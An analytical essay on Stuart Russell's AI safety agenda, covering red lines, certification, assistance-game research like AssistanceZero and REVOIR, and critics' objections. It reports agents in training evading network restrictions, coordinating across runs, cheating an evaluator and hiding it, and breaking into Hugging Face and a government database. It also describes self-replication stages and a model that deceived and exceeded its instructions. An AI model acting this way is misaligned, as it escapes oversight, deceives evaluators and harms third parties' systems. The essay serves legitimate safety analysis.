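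*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave more reassuring results. It split self-replication into four stages: getting money and computing power, getting hold of the model's files, installing them on new machines, and keeping them running there. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. In 15 of the families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. When only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted, that fell to 9 families. The models could rent servers and take poorly protected files, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that many companies require and to set up copies that would last.

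These results are compatible, because copying files to a machine that the experimenter provides is much easier than surviving without an owner. Pan and colleagues showed that systems could make copies, which crossed the Beijing line because that line concerns ability. Most of their trials didn't cross Russell's line, because the researchers had asked for the copies.

The weaknesses found in *RepliBench* are also less reassuring than they seem, because moderate progress on each stage can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. If the four stages are independent, an agent with a 0.7 chance of passing each one completes all four 24 per cent of the time, and an agent with a 0.95 chance does so 81 per cent of the time. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those tested. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites a forecast that Google DeepMind reported in 2024,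 which gave 2027 as the median date for AI that can replicate and spread across the internet.

### The agents that got out in 2026

AI agents crossed a different red line first. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes what agents did in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests between May and July 2026. They got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

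In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The break-in at Hugging Face is a nearly ideal case for Russell's red lines. Breaking into other people's computers is easy to define, illegal nearly everywhere, and on every list he has made since 2023. The messages between runs are a harder case for the red line on self-replication. People worry about copies partly because many copies could act together, but these agents could coordinate without copying themselves because OpenAI had already started many runs.

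Researchers disagree about the lesson. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, concedes in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. But it worries more about training, because agents trained by today's methods may develop their own goals, break safety rules on purpose and hide what they have done. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that this treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They think the panel neglects a remedy that already works, holding companies liable.

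Behavioural red lines make this disagreement less important. If the law requires developers to ensure that their AI systems do not break into computers, OpenAI is responsible whether the cause was a misaligned goal or a badly configured network. A regulator would still need to know the cause to decide what OpenAI must fix. Better network security would be enough only if the agents had no reason to keep looking for ways out.

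The incident also exposes a gap in Russell's design. In 2023 he proposed that developers prove their systems safe before release, but that requirement would have come too late for these agents, which did their damage during training and testing. Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, reports a proposal that addresses this gap. Bengio, the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues want models that can hack to be cut off from the internet by default. Russell's proof-checking hardware would also help, since it would check a program every time it ran, including in the developer's laboratory.

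### Certificates instead of a slower race

By the autumn of 2026 Russell was asking for more than a few red lines. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published a letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which several rival executives supported. He compared his plan to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows the race when the track is dangerous but doesn't stop it. Under the plan, independent safety evaluators would work inside the companies, and the leading companies in democratic countries would share standards.

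Russell rejected the comparison, according to InternetUA, which cited The Guardian. A new aircraft enters service only when it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He compared the alternative to Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping to have finished the tests by then. A slower race gives developers more time for safety work, but they may still release a system before that work is done, whereas certification blocks release until the tests are finished.

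He repeated the demand in October, after OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra. InternetUA reports that he called for mandatory state certification of models before they reach the market. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the withdrawn model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

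Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. This is the best argument for a certificate, which would give the decision to somebody with no product to sell. OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and bore the consequences of failing, and another company might have judged the same results more leniently.

Even with certification, reliable evidence of how a model behaves would be hard to get. The tests caught a model that deceived more than its predecessors. A model that deceived just as often but recognised when it was being tested might have passed, and a government certificate would then have made people trust it more. Russell's comparison with aircraft is weakest here, because an aircraft can't detect an inspection and change its behaviour.

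### The end-of-2026 deadline

Developers can escape national rules by moving abroad, and foreign developers can ignore them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* therefore asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Russell, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

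Its organisers suggested several steps for 2026. The UN's scientific panel could publish a brief on clear and verifiable red lines, and a UN meeting in Geneva in July could agree on a list. By December, the General Assembly or a group of willing states could open negotiations on a treaty. The Call set a deadline for red lines to be in operation, but the organisers' plan would only have started treaty negotiations by then.

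By early December, governments had reached no such agreement. The panel's first brief, on the OpenAI incident, reviewed possible measures but recommended none. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for red lines and independent verification in September, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Later that month, US President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

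On 25 November a UN committee approved a much more modest text, which would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Two days earlier the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would mean late 2027, and the framework may not contain any red lines.

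There has been some smaller-scale progress. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The Global Call's organisers held six workshops in five countries, and the same six dangers, including loss of control and offensive hacking, came up at every one. This suggests that governments might agree more easily on what to forbid than on who should check compliance.

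The organisers point out that states have solved harder political problems. States banned biological weapons during the Cold War, and inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Those inspectors could visit and weigh the stockpiles, but a copy of an AI model can fit on a portable drive, which is easy to hide. Running a large model takes many specialised chips, which are much harder to hide, so inspectors of AI systems would probably have to start with the hardware.

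## Whether assistance can guide systems built by scaling

Laws can keep some dangerous machines off the market, but people will still want capable ones. Russell's fifth premise is that developers can build those as assistants. For years there was little evidence for this. Researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals, in which, for example, a robot collected lemons or gemstones on a small grid. Meanwhile, AI companies were making neural networks more capable mainly by scaling, which means training larger networks with more data and computing power.

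### Building a house without seeing the plan

The best evidence that assistance games can handle harder problems comes from *AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and six colleagues at Berkeley. They built an assistance game in Minecraft, where players place and remove blocks. A person can see the plan of a house, and an assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are over 10^400 possible houses. The pair earns a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses one for each mistake.

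The assistant learns about the plan by watching the person. Some jobs need very little information. For example, the assistant can dig out the middle of the foundation once the person has outlined it. The final decorations need a lot more information.

The method extends AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human. AlphaZero plays out many continuations before each move and favours the moves that lead to good results. This works in chess because the program is given the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant isn't told what the person will do next or which house they want, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict both. The same network also suggests promising actions and estimates how many points are still to come.

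During training, the program runs 100 simulations before each move. In each one, it picks an action for the assistant, draws a reply for the person from the predicted probabilities, and scores the result by averaging over the possible houses the network predicts. The assistant then usually takes the action the simulations favoured most, and the network learns from what happens.

Suppose the network is 60 per cent sure that a block of earth needs to be removed. Digging it out now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. If the person's next move will show whether the block needs to be removed, the assistant can wait and dig only if it does. Waiting is worth 0.6 points on average, or 0.57 with a 5 per cent discount for the delay, so the assistant should leave the block alone for now and do something else.

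Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 houses that weren't used in training, and a program that imitates people took the person's place. They compared the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the points it earns without planning ahead.

| | Share of the house finished | Actions by the person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70.8% | 200 | none |
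| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with extra rewards and hints | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

An untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, so the assistant trained with PPO learned to do almost nothing. It became slightly useful when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks and added a hint about which blocks were right. But they warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. An assistant that shares the person's payoff has no such incentive.

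The method also needs a model of human behaviour for the assistant to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and tried eight models. Real people finished 42 per cent of a house in five minutes. A model that approximated Boltzmann rationality, the usual assumption in the theory, finished 96 per cent. One that copied the recorded moves finished 17 per cent, because small errors accumulated. A hybrid that planned ahead but stayed close to the recordings finished 44 per cent. The hybrid models generally produced the best assistants, and the models that built too well produced the worst.

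They then trained two assistants in ways that resemble current commercial practice. One predicted the person's next action and took it when confident, much as code-completion tools do. The other also learned to copy a skilled human helper. In tests where the hybrid model played the person, it needed 245 actions on its own. These two assistants saved it four or five of those actions, while AssistanceZero saved about 65.

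Finally, 16 people each built a house four times, in varying order: alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a skilled human helper. They rated the copying assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, since it removed similar blocks after they had removed one or two wrong ones.

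The comparison with commercial methods is less convincing than the comparison with PPO. The copying assistant learned from only nine sessions with a human helper, whereas chatbots learn from enormous amounts of text, so its poor score may partly reflect a lack of data. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out RLHF, because a rater can hardly say whether a step to the left is better than a step up.

The game is much simpler than most tasks people want help with. It has a box of 1,100 positions and an unlimited supply of blocks. The person has a complete plan that never changes, and the computer can count exactly how far the house is from it. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. The game also had no off switch, so although it showed that an assistant can learn from corrections, it didn't test whether the assistant would accept being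 shut down.

### Assistants that talk

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers could train a language model in the same way, with messages in place of blocks. A second model would play a user with a task, and a third would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Of the three, only the assistant wouldn't know the task in advance. In programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the code has to pass. If the user couldn't see some of the tests, the assistant would still be rewarded for fixing bugs that the user hadn't noticed.

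*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes very similar training. The simulated users have goals drawn from real chatbot conversations, and the judges know the goal while the assistant doesn't. The study also examines the gap between simulated and real users, which matters because an assistant could learn habits that suit only the simulation. In Minecraft, 18 recorded sessions were enough for a decent human model, but conversation varies far more than building.

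Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, added the reasoning of an assistance game to a language model without changing the model itself. Their program, REVOIR, has the model list what the user might mean and score how well each guess fits the conversation. REVOIR simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could act with each answer. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of answering.

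Suppose Alice writes "book a table for Friday", and the program assigns a probability of 0.6 to dinner with her mother and 0.4 to lunch with colleagues. The right booking is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, so booking dinner straight away is worth 6 on average. If asking subtracts 1, asking first is worth 9, so the program asks. But if Alice can correct a wrong booking afterwards, and this subtracts only 2, booking dinner is worth 6 + 0.4 × (10 − 2) = 9.2 on average. The program then books dinner and waits to see if she objects.

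On a set of household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when a question would help, and asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. So more reasoning doesn't by itself make a model behave as Russell's fourth premise predicts.

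Developers can't fix this just by making models ask more questions. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a fairly small language model trained to predict how a user would reply to a draft and to improve the draft before sending it. When the model was encouraged to ask more questions, its scores fell in mathematics, coding and writing. This fits the theory, in which many questions aren't worth asking.

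An assistant also has to know how unsure it is. In Alice's case, asking is worth 9, so unless a mistake would be easy to correct, the program should book without asking only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. If it reports 95 per cent confidence but is right only 80 per cent of the time, it skips the question and earns an average of 8 instead of 9. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) reports that the probabilities language models give don't seem to reflect their real uncertainty well enough to help them work together. In tests with four OpenAI models on a maze, adjusting the probabilities for each model's typical errors improved the results of all four. But this adjustment requires a record of how often a model has been wrong, and no such record exists for situations the model hasn't yet met.

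*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write only the predictable parts of a program and leave the rest to the programmer, without inferring the programmer's goals. Suppose another model gives the next three words probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.6, and the combined probability must stay above 0.9. The first two words have a combined probability of 0.97, but the third lowers it to 0.58, so the assistant writes two words and stops. The programmer keeps the design decisions, and the developers don't need a list of preferences or a rule for inferring them. But because the assistant ignores goals, it gives the same help to a programmer who is writing a virus.

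### What training selects

These results all concern how systems behave, but Rohin Shah's main doubt is about why they behave that way. He thinks assistance games are a good framework, but doesn't see how they would make AI safe if general-purpose AI comes from scaling up deep learning.

Training a neural network is a kind of search in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well on the training examples. The result is in effect a program that nobody wrote. For Russell's argument to apply, that program has to be uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence of it. But training constrains only what the program does on the examples, and many different programs behave the same way on those examples.

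Suppose a company trains an agent to ask before paying suspicious invoices. It might get an agent that asks because it isn't sure the owner wants to pay, or one that asks whenever an invoice is for more than £1,000, because all the suspicious invoices in training were that large. Both agents get perfect scores, so training doesn't favour the uncertain one. When a fraudster sends an invoice for £900, the uncertain agent asks and the other pays. The company could add small suspicious invoices to the examples, but it can't anticipate every way the two agents might differ.

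In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Alexander adds that this kind of training has no natural place for uncertainty about preferences. Developers can choose what to reward, but they don't know how to translate a concept into the network's internal workings.

AssistanceZero's designers gave it a separate prediction of the person's goal and a planner that uses that prediction. When they turned the planner off after training and let the network choose actions directly, it did just as well, finishing 80.2 per cent of the house with 158 actions by the person, because the network had learned to imitate the planner. A company would want to leave the planner off to save computing power, but an engineer could then no longer check that each action followed from the predicted goal.

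### Keeping track of what people might want

AssistanceZero stores a probability for each type of block at each position, rather than for each of the 10^400 possible houses. These 11,000 numbers are enough to score an action because the points add up block by block.

Many human preferences don't add up this way. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want a weekend in Rome or in Oslo. An assistant that kept separate probabilities for her flight and her hotel would assign each city 0.5 for both. It would then rate a flight to Rome and a hotel in Oslo as highly as a flight and hotel in the same city.

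REVOIR avoids this by keeping whole guesses, such as "a weekend in Rome". But a short list gives no weight to anything missing from it, which was Yudkowsky's worry about a bad prior. REVOIR can recover from some omissions because the language model can add new guesses after each message. If Alice mentions that she is learning Portuguese, the model might add Lisbon, which strict Bayesian updating couldn't do.

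The weights on the guesses are less trustworthy, because they are a language model's ratings of how well each guess fits the conversation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues considered using the probabilities the model assigns to words instead, but typos and text length can distort them. The ratings work for household tasks, where a wrong weight leads only to a poor plan. An assistant that had to decide whether to resist a shutdown order would need much more reliable weights.

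### The cost of solving the game

The number of possible strategies also grows quickly. With ten possible preferences and ten actions each for the human and the assistant, the human has 10^10 ways to match actions to preferences, and the assistant has 10^10 ways to respond. A game with one move each therefore has 10^20 pairs of strategies.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found a way to learn good strategies without searching through all of these pairs. Over many rounds, the two players' earnings are guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Halving the average shortfall from that level takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players share a code from the start. The researchers also prove that, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute, no efficient algorithm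 can guarantee a higher percentage in every game.

The 63 per cent guarantee holds even for the hardest games, and many games are easier. The pair making paperclips and staples earned almost everything they could have. But the conditions for the guarantee may be hard to meet. The human has to follow a learning algorithm too, and the assistant has to find out after each round how many points it earned. What the human wants also must not depend on what the assistant did earlier, so the guarantee wouldn't cover the woman whose robot got her used to noodles.

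Lazarski and Fisac likewise say that a robot that has to respond immediately generally can't find exact solutions, except in special cases such as their block-building game.

Approximate solutions take less computation. AssistanceZero trained on about 8 million moves with 100 simulations each, or roughly 800 million simulations. It could then run in real time on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The amount of computation needed is therefore probably the least serious of these objections. But Russell's proof that a machine will defer assumes that the machine correctly calculates which action is best, and an approximate solver sometimes won't.

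### From Minecraft to the real world

Russell told Alexander in 2022 that people did know how to make machines play assistance games, except for systems based purely on deep learning. AlphaZero also uses a neural network, but he described it and similar programs as "old-fashioned search-tree players", which can be given an objective directly. AssistanceZero later showed that he was right, at least for Minecraft.

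Yudkowsky accepted that programmers can train such systems to pursue simple goals in artificial worlds. He doubted that this would carry over to more capable systems, partly because nobody knows whether a system trained this way would keep its goal once it became generally intelligent and could build other AI systems. He also pointed out that programmers can define a goal only in terms of what the machine senses, or in a world whose workings they know completely. In Minecraft, the computer has a record of where every block is. A real building robot would have a camera, and if it earned points for an image of a finished wall, it could hold a photograph of one in front of the lens.

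The proposed training for language models has a similar weakness, because the assistant earns reward when the judge believes the task is complete. Laidlaw and colleagues expect less deception than with RLHF, since the judge would know the real goal and be as capable as the assistant. That should help, but the judge could still make mistakes, and the assistant would learn to exploit them. If honest work convinced the judge 70 per cent of the time and a false report of success did so 80 per cent of the time, training would favour the false report.

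A more capable assistant may also have less reason to listen. The Minecraft assistant responds to corrections because the person has seen the plan and it hasn't. The better it predicts the plan, the less it needs the person, which raises the problem of fully updated deference again. To test this, researchers could give increasingly capable assistants an off switch and a user who sometimes makes mistakes, then measure how often the assistants obey. AssistanceZero is a good starting point for such an experiment, but its existing results don't show how the experiment would turn out.

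### Is the idea irrelevant to deep learning?

Some researchers go further and say that assistance games are mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. The alignment researcher Alex Turner took this view with moderate confidence. Others have cited Shah in support of it, but Shah says they misread him.

He says developers can use deep learning to solve assistance games, as he and his colleagues have done, because the games describe what a system should do, not how to build it. He also thinks chatbots have turned out much like the assistants the theory describes, though he doubts the theory contributed much to this. He now works mostly on making systems do what their designers intend, which he considers the more urgent problem.

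Other critics say that the framework leaves almost all the work undone, because the hard part is the rule for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Shah replied by comparing the framework to the rocket equation, which relates a rocket's change in speed to the fuel it burns. Shah argued that someone who wanted to reach the Moon should be excited to discover the equation, even with 99 per cent of the work still ahead.

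Shah is right that the framework remains useful for deciding how an assistant should behave, as REVOIR shows by using it to work out when a language model should ask a question. But Russell's argument for safety requires the machine to defer because it is uncertain about what humans want. If nobody can tell whether a trained network defers for that reason, the proof gives no assurance that the network is safe.

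### Planes and giant birds

Russell thinks the companies have chosen the wrong technology. In his 2024 talk, he imagined a history in which aeroplanes lost out to a rival industry that bred larger and larger birds, until they had wingspans of 150 to 200 feet and could carry passengers. The breeders asked the American aviation regulator to certify the birds, but it refused because in all the tests they ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, so the breeders lobbied Congress to get rid of the rules.

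AI companies say they can't make high-confidence statements about the safety of their systems, and that a law requiring such statements would let China win. Russell answers that this is a problem with the technology they chose, which the rest of humanity doesn't have to solve for them. He also dislikes the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that the systems arrive like an alien spaceship and safety researchers then have to deal with them.

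Russell would rather build AI from parts that engineers understand, put together in ways they understand, so that they could analyse the whole system as they would a nuclear power plant. One technique he suggests is probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes down how causes lead to observations and the computer infers the likely causes from the observations.

An invoice checker built this way might start with a 1 per cent chance that any invoice is fraudulent, and assume that fraudsters never deliver anything while honest suppliers send an invoice before delivery 5 per cent of the time. If an invoice arrives and nothing has been delivered, the probability of fraud is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 per cent. If the checker makes a mistake, an engineer can find the number responsible and change it. Such a program also has an obvious place for uncertainty, and Alexander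 couldn't find one in deep learning.

The drawback is that somebody has to write the program. Writing one for invoices is manageable, but nobody has written one for everything people ask a chatbot. Russell conceded that assistance systems weren't ready either, saying that nobody could yet tell people to "throw away your ChatGPT".

The bird story makes a fair point about the burden of proof. A regulator doesn't have to approve a dangerous product just because its makers chose a design that nobody can certify. But the story includes a working aeroplane, and Russell doesn't yet have a working alternative to language models. If a regulator had turned down the language models of 2024, people would have had to wait for an alternative or do without.

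### Were language models a detour?

Russell also doubted that systems built by scaling would get much further. In 2024 he said that large language models "may be a detour" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. His textbook co-author Peter Norvig disagreed and thought researchers already had the basic template, as the Wright brothers did for the aeroplane.

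Russell repeated his doubts on a podcast in February 2026. According to a summary of the interview on the site Stellar Moments, he called the current approach "fundamentally impoverished" and said AGI was still several major breakthroughs away. He argued that neural networks are circuits, which can express far less than programs can. A circuit passes its input through a fixed number of steps, while a program can repeat a step as often as a problem requires. He said a person can learn from four or five examples what an AI system might need billions to learn. He also suggested that the productivity gains from AI in programming might be illusory.

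The point about circuits applies to a language model that answers in a single pass. But a model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back can take many more steps, and it can also write and run programs. Russell didn't think more reasoning of this kind would be enough.

By December 2026 this looked much too pessimistic. Models descended from large language models had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Russell may still be right that they learn inefficiently, or that another technology will eventually replace them. But they could become capable enough to resist human control before any replacement arrives.

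This weakens Russell's reply to Shah. If the first dangerous systems are scaled-up neural networks, the fact that assistance games suit systems with explicit planners won't help much. Developers would have to train a network to be an assistant without being able to check its reasoning, or put something like REVOIR around it and hope the network's guesses about people were sound.

The same progress also helps assistance games, which need a realistic model of humans and a good list of what people might want. Both were very hard to write by hand, but language models can now supply rough versions, and better models should supply better ones. However, a developer who used them would be relying on parts that nobody fully understands, which Russell wanted to avoid.

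His complaint about safety has held up much better than his forecast. The birds in his story could fly well enough to carry passengers, but the problem was how they treated those passengers. The problem with the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the deceptive model that OpenAI scrapped was also their behavior, not a lack of ability.

Russell's critics don't have a proven alternative. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who invented RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, there will be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control one, and he hopes AI systems will work out a solution themselves. Given those odds, it would be a mistake to abandon assistance games because they don't yet fit the way companies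 train networks. But Russell's case assumes that developers can build such assistants at the level of capability that matters, and so far they have built them only for small houses, household plans and ambiguous questions.
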